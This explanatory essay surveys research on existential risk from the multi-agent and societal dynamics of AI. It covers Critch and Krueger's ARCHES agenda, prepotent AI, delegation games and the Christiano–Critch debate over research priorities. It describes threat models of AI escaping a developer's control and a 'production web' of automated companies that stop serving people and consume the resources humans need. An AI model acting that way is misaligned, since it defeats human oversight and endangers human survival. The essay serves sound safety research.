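# Research priorities for reducing existential risk from the multi-agent and societal dynamics of AI

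## Why aligning each AI system may not be enough for human survival

AI existential safety is the effort to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable loss. Most technical research in the field is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what a particular person or institution wants. A smaller body of research studies how many AI systems, people, companies and states interact. The worry behind it is that things could go badly wrong even if every AI system were aligned, much as traffic can jam even when every driver is competent.

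### Existential risk and alignment

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently ruin its potential. The word "prematurely" matters because humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only in the heat death of the universe, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The definition also covers losses short of extinction, such as a civilisation that collapses and never recovers or, on most readings, one in which people survive but have no say over their future.

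Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose a narrower target, the survival of the human species, because it is concrete and easy to agree on. They would count a planet of thriving machines with no people left as extinction, whereas Bostrom might not, because he uses "humanity" for any intelligent life that originates on Earth. Critch widened the scope again in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), where existential safety covers any risk from AI that is morally comparable to extinction.

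Alignment is a more modest aim. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, a definition he had defended in his post *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). The word "trying" is deliberate, since an aligned assistant can still book the wrong flight by mistake. Some writers use "alignment" for the far larger goal of making AI technology as a whole serve human values. In that sense, alignment is enough for survival more or less by definition, so whether it is enough is an open question only in the narrow sense.

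### Counting the people and the machines

An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Critch and Krueger describe these arrangements by the number of human stakeholders, followed by the number of AI systems. One person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is in a single/single situation. A shopkeeper who has one agent ordering stock and another setting prices is in a single/multi situation, and the pricing agent may discount something the ordering agent no longer buys. A family that shares one smart thermostat and cannot agree on the temperature is in a multi/single situation. Commuters whose separate navigation apps all send them down the same side street are in a multi/multi situation.

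A company can count as a "single" human if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat them as one person. Critch and Krueger doubt that any powerful system would stay single/single (one human, one AI system) for long, because its makers would want to sell copies, rivals would imitate it, and outsiders would demand a share of control.

### How faithful agents produce a bad result

An externality is a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision, such as the harm to people downstream when a factory pollutes a river. Critch expects the law to deal less effectively with harms that several actors cause together than with harms from a single actor, because courts find it easier to punish damage when one party is responsible.

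Two hypothetical companies, A and B, fish the same lake. Each lets an AI agent set its catch and tells the agent to earn as much as possible. An agent can either hold back, which leaves enough fish to breed, or fish hard. The numbers are profits in millions.

| | B's agent holds back | B's agent fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A's agent fishes hard** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

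If B's agent holds back, A's agent earns 5 by fishing hard and 3 by holding back. If B's agent fishes hard, A's agent earns 1 by fishing hard and nothing by holding back. So A's agent fishes hard either way. B's agent faces the same choice and also fishes hard, so each company earns 1 when each could have earned 3.

Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. Both agents fishing hard is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is better for both companies, but it is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking it.

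Each agent in the story competently did what its principal wanted, and a more faithful agent would have made the same choice, so the outcome was not a failure of alignment. It didn't depend on greed either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument works for players with any goals, so the table would be the same if the two companies were charities raising money for different diseases.

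Sourbut, Hammond and Wood generalise this in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). Their delegation game has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. They measure how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's, and how close the agent comes to the best response to the others' actions. They prove that both measures can be perfect for every agent while the game's only Nash equilibrium is almost as bad as possible. They measure the loss as the gap between the best achievable average payoff and the average payoff at equilibrium, divided by the gap between the players' average best and average worst payoffs. In the lake example, the loss is (3 − 1) / (5 − 0), or 40 per cent. If the payoffs were 101, 100, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it would be 99/101, about 98 per cent.

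The proof shows that such games exist, but not how common they are. People do escape them, and one way is a binding agreement, which the basic game rules out by assumption. Sourbut and colleagues give an example in which two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2, less a congestion penalty if both pick the same road. Both cars take the motorway and get 3 each, because switching to the coast road would leave a car with only 2. Splitting up would give a higher total, with 6 for one car and 2 for the other. If the payoffs are in money and the cars can make enforceable deals, the motorway car can pay the other any amount between 1 and 3, and neither will be worse off than if both had taken the motorway. The cars lack a way to make such a deal, and making either one more loyal to its passenger would not provide it.

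Repeated interaction can also keep agents from betraying each other. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into betraying each other every round. Commenting on the experiment, John Nash observed that restraint can be an equilibrium when nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose each fishing agent holds back until the other cheats, and fishes hard forever after. If each season has an even chance of being followed by another, holding back has an expected value of 6, and so does cheating (5 now, plus an expected 1 from the ruined seasons to come). If the chance of another season is any higher, holding back is worth more. But the threat works only if there is a later round in which to punish the cheat, and there is no later round after a mistake that kills everyone.

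### Accidents, misuse and structure

Discussions of AI risk long divided it into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses a system to cause harm. Misuse alone shows that a system can be dangerous even when it does what its user intends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle.

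The overfished lake is an example of structural risk, a category that Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* alongside accidents and misuse. It covers harm that comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. By their test, a danger has structural causes if it would stay much the same even if one person or one system behaved better. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope got so steep can be more useful than asking who set off the slide.

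AI can change the structure in which states make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made hidden submarines easy to find, a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons or malfunctions. Structure can also affect AI, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate with Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018. Early commentary blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting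 the unit.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define the label more strictly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They apply it only to harms that arise from interaction among several people, organisations or AI systems and would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. They expect most multi/multi failures to meet this definition.

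The boundaries between accident, misuse and structural risk remain unclear. The engineers at Uber made a choice, and a commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, objected to calling the result simply an accident. The discussion under another post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, raised negligence, where nobody intends the harm but somebody is still to blame. *Clarifications* treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that reading, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much of a given danger would go away if the incentives changed.

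### What makes a research problem a priority

People who choose between research problems usually begin with importance, tractability and neglectedness. Existential risks can seem overwhelmingly important because of the number of future lives at stake. Bostrom estimates that at least 10,000 trillion human lives of normal length are still to come if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. This number is the same for every cause of extinction, so it cancels out when comparing two research areas that aim to prevent extinction. The comparison then depends on how likely each cause is and how much of the risk the research could remove.

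Structural risks tend to be less tractable, meaning that extra effort achieves less. Shah and colleagues say these risks are much harder for a developer to address because they often need new norms or institutions, and leave them out of their plan for that reason. Critch sees more room for technical work, because computer scientists who solve a problem early make later laws feasible. A government can hardly require AI companies to build something that nobody knows how to build, and a company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary algorithms are ten years away rather than one.

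A problem is neglected when it gets little work relative to what it needs. This matters because the tenth researcher on a problem usually adds more than the thousandth. As one sign that multi-agent risks are neglected, the Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) noted that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation even though those systems would soon interact.

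Critch also considers whether companies will do the research anyway. He has little enthusiasm for research on making AI robust in unfamiliar conditions, because companies cannot sell products that fail outside the laboratory and so will pay for that research themselves. They have little such incentive to protect against extinction, because the benefits are spread across all present and future people, and a company that paid for the protection would capture almost none of them.

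Critch's last and most contentious consideration is that research that makes AI more reliable may also lead companies to release it sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. How much this matters depends on how companies decide when to release. If a company releases a product once its reliability reaches 80 on some scale, better reliability research brings the launch forward without making the product more reliable at launch. Critch thinks this is roughly how things work. In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano suggested that companies add up several qualities. If a company releases once reliability and speed total 150, the same research might lead to a launch at 90 and 60 instead of 80 and 70, giving the public a slower but safer system. Neither offered data on real launches.

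### Most of the problem, or one part of it

The case for putting alignment first is that AI systems much more competent than people may try to do things nobody wants, and developers can prevent this if they can control what their systems are trying to do. Christiano agrees that many important problems would remain. He expects familiar institutions to address them, with firms and governments using aligned AI, and AI systems representing individual people in markets and democracies. Aligned systems might also help people negotiate and draft agreements, which the fishing companies needed. He considers improving institutions one of the most valuable things anyone could work on, but doubts that computer scientists are the best people to do it.

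Critch replied that giving every individual a powerful and loyal agent does not by itself make a society healthier, and might speed up its destruction. He wants systems that fit into society from the start, with workings that outsiders can inspect and see are fair. He assigned the largest share of his probability of existential failure, though not necessarily over half, to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. There are historical examples to support both men's views. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, rival firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden plunge in the American stock market that none of those firms had planned.

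The two agree that alignment is useful but would leave some problems unsolved. They disagree about how big those problems are and whether institutions built for human speed could handle them. Christiano said an argument about the relative size of the risks would do the most to change his mind.

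## Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda and its ranking of research areas

Critch's side of this argument grew out of ARCHES, a June 2020 report in which he and Krueger described 29 directions for technical research. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They did not try to show that a catastrophe was likely, and they declined to rank the directions. Five months later, Critch scored and ranked ten existing fields of AI research. He gave one of the two lowest scores to research on learning human preferences, a central part of alignment.

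### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger define the danger by its effects. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if nobody could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed that it should stop. People might still be able to steer a prepotent technology without being able to stop it.

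Critch and Krueger prefer the concept of prepotence to "superintelligence" because a system could be unstoppable without being clever in most respects. A virus can kill an intelligent animal by multiplying faster than the animal's immune system can respond, and machines that copied themselves fast enough could overwhelm a civilisation in the same way. A system might also become prepotent by outdoing the world's scientists and engineers, or by persuading nations to give up control of their resources. The definition also covers groups of systems, so an economy of automated companies could be prepotent even if no single company in it was.

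Most changes on that scale would be bad for us. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent technology built with no effort to keep people safe would probably make the Earth unlivable, just as a planet picked at random probably would be.

Nobody builds AI at random, which weakens the comparison with a random planet. Developers test their systems, and nearly all developers want to stay alive. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they do not estimate how much would be enough. They also ask why anyone should take the risk when AI that people can still stop could be highly beneficial.

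Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "misaligned" if humanity cannot survive it. Even a system that obeyed its owner perfectly could be misaligned in this sense.

### How people could come to deploy it

Critch and Krueger sort the possible disasters with a series of questions about the developers. If no single team was mainly responsible for the technology, the cause was uncoordinated development. If one team was responsible, it may have failed to see that the technology was prepotent, or seen that and wrongly believed that people would survive. A team that understood both the prepotence and the danger may have lost control of the technology through an accident, a theft or the system's own escape. Otherwise, the team deployed it on purpose, out of malice, indifference or confusion.

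Alignment research is most directly relevant when a team misjudges its own system, and less so when the danger doesn't come from one team's mistake. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A runs an AI system that manages machine-learning experiments but lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it, Group A's system finds the algorithm, and the combination is prepotent. Neither group built the combined system, so neither checked whether people could survive it. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own economic interest and the damage comes from all the countries' emissions together.

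They also describe four social conditions that would make all this more likely, and say there may be others. Developers racing against each other might cut corners. Machines might displace people from the economy until people had nothing left to bargain with. People might become mentally or physically weaker through relying on AI. Public discussion of the risk might deteriorate, for instance because the subject became party-political or too many early warnings proved false.

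### Twenty-nine directions

ARCHES identifies three abilities that people need to delegate tasks to AI systems successfully. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail. Similarly, a manager needs to know what a new employee can do, explain the job to him, and be able to revoke his access to the building if those steps fail.

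Critch and Krueger group their 29 research directions by these abilities and by the numbers of humans and AI systems involved, with the number of humans again listed first. The directions fall into the resulting categories as follows.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single/single** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| **Single/multi** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| **Multi/single** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
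| **Multi/multi** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Critch and Krueger's agenda warns against concentrating on one human and one machine (single/single), yet it lists twelve directions under that heading and only four under many humans and many machines. This is partly because they put each direction under the simplest situation to which it applies. Work on making AI systems transparent therefore counts as single/single, even though it would help in all the other situations too.

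The empty cell is for controlling many AI systems that serve one person, where Critch and Krueger could name problems but no research that someone could start on. One problem is that a safe way to switch off one system may be unsafe when applied to all of them. A hospital can cope with one doctor taking a sick day, but not with all its doctors being out on the same day. Switching off only some of the systems can be worse than switching off all of them, because those still running may depend on the others. For example, it is normally safe for a pilot to take off, but not while the air traffic controllers are on strike.

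Three of the multi-stakeholder directions show what kind of work they had in mind.

**Sharing control of a system.** Two institutes that are each developing a powerful AI technology, and worry about the risks the other will take, could give each other some direct control over how the technologies are used. In the simplest version, a program runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Cryptography offers more general methods, known as secure multi-party computation, and another proposal is to divide the parts of a trained system physically between its owners. Sharing control is meant to weaken the incentive to race, because a developer with a say over its rival's system has less need to finish first. But a partner who can stop the system can also threaten to stop it, and that threat would be a powerful weapon if a country's food distribution depended on the system. Critch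 and Krueger treat this as a reason to avoid building systems whose sudden shutdown would do widespread harm.

**Deciding who needs oversight.** Critch and Krueger want thresholds for regulating AI developers, based on what a group would need to build prepotent AI. American farms are similarly subject to certain environmental rules once they pass a given size or store a given amount of fuel. Some computing would be obviously safe, some would require precautions by the developer, some would need outside inspection, and some would be forbidden. It is difficult to find these thresholds without building prepotent AI. They suggest measuring how much extra processing speed and memory help a system win games against people or other programs, and working towards a theory that predicts which of two systems would dominate without running the contest. They also expect that developers would cluster just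 below any published threshold, and that a list of what it takes to build prepotent AI would help people who wanted to build it.

**Keeping a place for people.** The last direction concerns roles in which nobody would gain by replacing a person with a machine. It draws on program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Suppose the two fishing companies from the lake each submit a program, and each program can read the other before choosing. Both companies submit a program that holds back if the other is an exact copy and otherwise fishes hard, so each company earns 3. If company A substitutes any different program, B's program fishes hard and A gets at most 1, so neither company has a reason to switch. Both companies can therefore hold back in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with no court to enforce a deal.

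Cooperation that depends on the other program being an exact copy is fragile, and in 2019 Critch proved that programs can also cooperate by proving facts about each other's behaviour. But a person cannot give a machine a readable copy of her mind. Critch and Krueger worry that machines might come to trust one another on this basis and exclude people, because nobody can prove mathematically that a human will keep her word. As a first step, they propose using models of human decision-making from cognitive science as stand-ins for people, and looking for games in which the stand-in and the AI program are in equilibrium. How much assurance this gives depends on how accurately the model represents the person. The same research could also help machines cooperate stably with each other while still cooperating badly with people.

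Every direction in the agenda comes with a warning about possible bad side effects. Critch and Krueger say that if they had left out every direction with such risks, they would have had almost nothing to publish. One warning covers all the single/single work. Findings about one person and one AI system should help researchers understand more complicated cases, but products based on those findings may reach the market first. Many people would then be running many powerful systems before anyone had studied how the systems interact.

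### Scores for ten fields

In his November post, Critch turned from possible directions to fields that already had researchers and publications, and scored each field out of ten on several measures. Helpfulness is how much new contributions would reduce existential risk, after accounting for possible harmful uses by other people. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential risk would learn from working in the field. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, so a fashionable field can still be neglected. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had formed them with essentially no deference to other researchers.

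| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning readable to people) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability (holding people and institutions responsible for what their systems do) | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
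| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation (avoiding unwanted effects while doing a task) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training agents together by trial and error) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness (working reliably in unfamiliar conditions) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
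| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch also labels each field with the simplest situation to which it applies. Average helpfulness rises with the number of human stakeholders in that situation, from 2 for the three fields with none to 4.75 for the four with one and 7 for the three with several. The number of machines matters much less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with many AI systems but scores 2, because Critch expects companies to use it mostly for running fleets of fast-moving machines. He most likes the field's work on training competing agents to cooperate, but even that might help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people.

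Critch gave accountability an 8 largely because he hoped that studying it would make researchers who were already uneasy about opaque AI systems uneasy about opaque companies too. A drug company needs certification before it may create synthetic viruses, and must then follow standard safety procedures and submit to outside audits, but in 2020 a technology company could build any algorithm in its own laboratory, however dangerous. Accountability's educational score was only 3 because the field had produced little technical work, and Critch asked readers not to be put off by the low score.

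Interpretability gets the same score for different reasons. It should stop developers from misjudging their own systems and let outsiders object to a system's principles before the system does any damage. Critch thinks its most important use may be between rivals. Two companies or countries that rely heavily on AI may become so opaque to each other that neither dares to sign an agreement, but agents that partly understand each other's workings can sometimes cooperate where opaque ones cannot. This helps explain why interpretability ties for first place even though he classes it as single/single.

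Critch gives computational social choice a 7 because of the problems he expects after alignment succeeds. Developers would be under pressure to sell well-aligned AI rather than hoard it, so it would spread widely. Society would become harder to understand, and events would move too fast for people to monitor. Algorithms would then be needed to hold other algorithms accountable, and somebody would have to decide whose interests they should serve. He calls it a terrible idea to leave such questions to future AI systems, because people who had not studied the questions could not tell whether the answers were reasonable.

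Preference learning and robustness come last because their most likely users are companies with products to sell. Companies will pay for robustness, and for learning what their customers want, at least well enough to get them to click on advertisements. Critch also gave a low rating to alignment research in general, as it was done in 2020, because he thought it would also bring releases forward. He posted this view on the Alignment Forum and apologised to anyone it might offend. He added that when he started worrying about AI safety around 2011, other researchers told him it was too soon, and that he now heard alignment researchers say it was too soon to worry about the problems that would come after alignment.

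### A million operations

Agent foundations has the widest gap between its neglect and its helpfulness. Critch begins his case for studying it by imagining an operation that happens a million times, such as a person handing a task to an AI system, one AI system upgrading another, or an hour passing in which AI has more control over the Earth than people do. A million hours is about 114 years. To be just 55 per cent sure that none of the million operations causes a catastrophe, Critch says, we need to be at least 99.99994 per cent sure that each one won't.

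The figure is right. If every operation is safe with probability *p*, and each stays that safe given that the earlier ones went well, then all of them are safe with probability *p*^1,000,000. Setting this equal to 0.55 gives

*p* = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994,

or a failure rate of about 6 in 10 million. A rate of 1 in a million sounds almost as good, but it would leave only a 37 per cent chance of getting through. Critch makes a slip in the companion calculation. He says that to keep total damage under 100 units, each operation may cause at most 0.00001 units, but 100 divided by a million is 0.0001.

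The answer would change if the operations tended to succeed or fail together. If a million copies of one program either all share a fatal flaw or all lack it, then 55 per cent confidence in one copy is 55 per cent confidence in all of them, and testing one copy very thoroughly would provide most of the assurance needed for the rest. Real systems probably fall between this case and full independence, since copies share their flaws but run in different circumstances.

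The calculation also counts against the mark of 1 that Critch gave robustness research for helpfulness. He asks how anyone could know that an operation will be safe a million times after seeing it go well a thousand times in a controlled setting. A thousand successes rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, which is some 5,000 times the rate the calculation allows. Christiano pointed out in a comment on Critch's post that making a property hold beyond the conditions in which people tested it is basically the goal of robustness research. Critch gave the low mark because he thought companies would do the work anyway. But a company only needs its product to fail rarely enough to sell, and that failure rate could be thousands of times higher than the calculation allows.

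### Meeting demands before anyone makes them

Critch thinks technical research can reduce existential risk mainly through what he calls governance demands, which are social and political pressures on AI technology, such as the demand that it be fair or not cause human extinction. Researchers can try to guess which demands will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and start on solutions before lawmakers need them. Once one company has met a demand, others find it harder to claim that it can't be met. Critch warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are, since the method depends on people believing what researchers tell them.

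Critch regards fairness and interpretability research as responses to governance demands that already existed in 2020, and social choice research as preparation for a demand that had not yet arisen. He considers meeting and preparing for such demands the most important work a computer scientist can do for existential safety.

Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that a lack of technology was holding back regulation. Medical equipment makers have to document each step of development, and a regulator can keep a product off the market if the records are inadequate. Governments could impose the same rules on AI developers without any new invention, so Holtman ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did. His example shows that some important demands need no research, but not that all of them can do without it, because an inspector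 with complete records of how a company trained a system may still be unable to tell what the system will do.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, accepted the argument about governance demands but drew the opposite conclusion about the scores. He wrote that most demands will be for a property that is easy to name and hard to define. A natural way to meet such a demand is to work out which behaviour has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure the property holds in new situations. The training step uses much of what Critch classed as preference learning, and the last step is robustness. Shah expected this approach to ensure within a decade that language systems would almost never fool people into thinking they were human. If he is right about the method, two fields that Critch scored 1 are needed to deliver the benefits of fields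 he scored 6 to 8.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, thought many demands for accountability would be unjust and would do little for existential safety. He argued that an established company may persuade its regulator to go easy on it and hard on newcomers, and that people who know little about an activity may regulate it out of dislike. Critch had praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for giving humanity, or at least Europe, a bargaining position against technology companies. Filan replied that the European Union is not the same as the people of Europe. In his view, a company's board already makes it serve some people's interests, and regulation makes it serve other people's, which may or may not be an improvement.

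He conceded that letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably help reduce the risk of extinction, because almost everybody wants humanity to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology more soberly than its staff do.

Critch answered that he valued the GDPR for getting governments to start deciding what companies may do with data about people. He valued research on fairness because people fight less when things are fairer. He disagreed with Filan's analysis but accepted his conclusion that researchers should work only on legitimate demands. Researchers therefore have to judge which demands are legitimate, because showing that a demand is technically feasible strengthens it whether or not it is a good one.

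### Whether better alignment only brings deployment forward

Critch and Christiano argued about release decisions in terms of robustness, but the same logic applies to alignment. Adding dates to their two models shows how much preparation time is at stake.

Suppose a system now scores 40 for reliability and 50 for speed, and each score rises by 10 points a year. A burst of research then doubles the rise in reliability to 20 points a year. One company releases its system when reliability reaches 80, and another does so when the two scores add up to 150.

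| Release rule | Reliability research | Release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 80 | Ordinary | Year 4 | 80 | 90 |
| Reliability reaches 80 | Faster | Year 2 | 80 | 70 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 150 | Ordinary | Year 3 | 70 | 80 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 150 | Faster | Year 2 | 80 | 70 |

Under the first rule, which is close to Critch's view, society loses two years of preparation because of the research, and the released system is no more reliable. Under Christiano's rule, the public gets a system that is 10 points more reliable but arrives a year sooner, so Critch's worry is smaller but remains. The choice is then between a safer product and an extra year to prepare, which helps little if governments don't use it.

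Critch replied in 2021 that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that he felt it was roughly correct to treat it as the only factor. The Uber crash fits Christiano's model better, since the engineers who switched off the emergency brake were trading safety against how good the car seemed. But this is only one case, and it involved a test vehicle.

Both models assume that the standard stays fixed. This fits poorly with Critch's argument about governance demands, because research that persuades people a stricter standard is achievable may raise the standard. If the faster research led a regulator to require a reliability of 90, the first company would release after two and a half years. That is still earlier than year 4, but the system would be safer than either of the versions it would otherwise have released. The commenter Nisan made a similar point, suggesting that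 better alignment techniques could legitimise the demand that companies not sell products that do things literally nobody wants. Nisan would have accepted Critch's claim if any AI product good enough to pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits were also aligned well enough not to end the world, but did not believe this was true.

Critch claimed that contributing to robustness research does little for humanity's long-term fate. He still thought people concerned about existential risk should learn about it, and he did not advise anyone to fear it or stop discussing it.

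### Whether existing institutions could cope

Christiano expected existing institutions to manage with the help of aligned AI, and asked which risks technical research could still reduce if alignment succeeded and spread. Critch had predicted that people would lose track of what was happening in society. Christiano saw building AI that helps people understand society and act on it as itself a problem of aligning one system with one user. He also favoured making AI better at the particular tasks that help guide society in a good direction, and counted this among the most important kinds of research other than alignment.

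Critch answered that even a system that serves its user perfectly can cause trouble if outsiders cannot tell what it is doing, because they may fight over it or rush to build something to match it. A sufficiently capable aligned system might notice the problem and rebuild itself in a form that others could trust, if its user's interests required that. Critch preferred not to rely on this. He thought that designing systems to fit into society from the start was necessary to reduce existential risk to a level he considered tolerable, such as below 3 per cent or below 1 per cent.

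Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who was not convinced by Critch's priorities, distinguished progress in aligning one AI system with one user from progress in aligning all AI systems together with society. If the first kind falls behind AI's abilities, the future will contain virtually nothing of value. If only the second kind falls behind, a small group may seize absolute power, or factions may go to war. Which kind deserves more effort depends on how fast each would advance without help, how hard each is, whether one has to come first, and how bad the second kind of failure would be for everyone outside the winning group.

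Christiano questioned Kosoy's second outcome. He could not see why a method for aligning AI with one person would not work for a government that wanted to represent its citizens. Kosoy thought market forces would produce the outcome anyway, because companies and governments would use their capital to gain power through AI until the rest of the population became irrelevant. In her view, the obstacle was who would own the AI, not a gap in the technology. If so, technical research would help mainly by giving regulators something to require, which returns to the argument about governance demands.

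### The forecasts for 2030, and Critch's later views

Critch expected all ten fields to become less neglected by 2030, with the average score falling from 4.6 to 2.8. He forecast the largest drops, of four points each, for interpretability and multi-agent reinforcement learning. These forecasts matter to anyone choosing a career. Multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a crude measure of where an extra researcher would do the most good, though Critch did not combine his scores this way. By this measure, accountability ranks first on both the 2020 and 2030 figures, while interpretability falls from second to joint fifth.

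Critch's prediction that companies would pay for work on preference learning had held up well by 2026. His list of important papers in the field included a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on training AI systems from human comparisons of their behaviour, and chatbot developers now use such methods routinely.

The forecast of zero neglect for multi-agent reinforcement learning looks more doubtful. Training agents together may well be a popular technique by 2030, but the Cooperative AI Foundation still complained in 2025 that developers tested their systems in isolation. Critch had expected the field to grow without its researchers becoming more civic-minded. His forecasts are also hard to check because his scale measures progress against need. The need grows as AI becomes more powerful, so a field can double in size and remain as neglected as before.

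In his 2021 replies, Critch put less weight on the scores and more on the kind of disaster he had in mind. He told Kosoy that the majority of the probability he gave to human extinction from advanced AI lay in what he called unsafe robust agent-agnostic processes, meaning social or economic processes that continue regardless of which people or machines take part. He had just written a second post to show what such a process might look like. He had earlier told Christiano only that such processes made up the largest share of the risk.

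## Research on disasters with no single responsible system

Critch's second post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person, company or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" means that several AI-enabled powers coexist, rather than a single dominant one. His 2020 ranking of research fields had contained no concrete extinction scenario.

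### The production web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing software companies use it to build assistants that study a client's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that let it do so save money and decide faster, and the others start to lose business.

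Automated companies then start to trade with each other because it is faster. A builder that can settle a contract in minutes has little reason to wait a week for a supplier's committee, so it buys from an automated supplier. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities form a network with factories that can make almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. One company in the network develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. The network, which Critch calls a production web, can now keep running without outside input.

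People have little reason to object at this stage. Goods are cheap, and the workers who lose their jobs leave with generous retirement packages. Nobody can win a competition lawsuit, because the legal test is whether consumers are worse off, and they aren't. The companies switch from banks to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so auditors no longer have a paper trail. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

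By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing harmful objectives, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer need to please anybody. They use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

In Critch's story, the point of no return comes when people depend on the web but it can run without them. He gives no date for this, but it happens some time before anyone notices the harm. When he retold the story with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, they compared humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. In their version, the best remaining option is a shutdown followed by decades of economic dislocation, and possibly famine.

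### Why replacing one company changes little

Critch calls what drives the story a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who walks in front. It can be easier to talk the whole group into eating somewhere else than to talk one person out of going.

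He then retells the production web with different people and machines doing each job, and every version ends in extinction. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their own rules or lose importance.

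Competitive pressure keeps the process going even when individual companies resist it. If the head of a construction company refuses to automate, her prices stay high and she loses her customers to an automated rival. Shutting down the most aggressive rival wouldn't save her, because the next most aggressive one would take its customers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, wrote in a comment (as tkgilbert) that such outcomes are better explained by roles, such as producer and consumer, than by particular firms. He would look at whether an industry has monopolies, unions or a regulator that the companies have captured.

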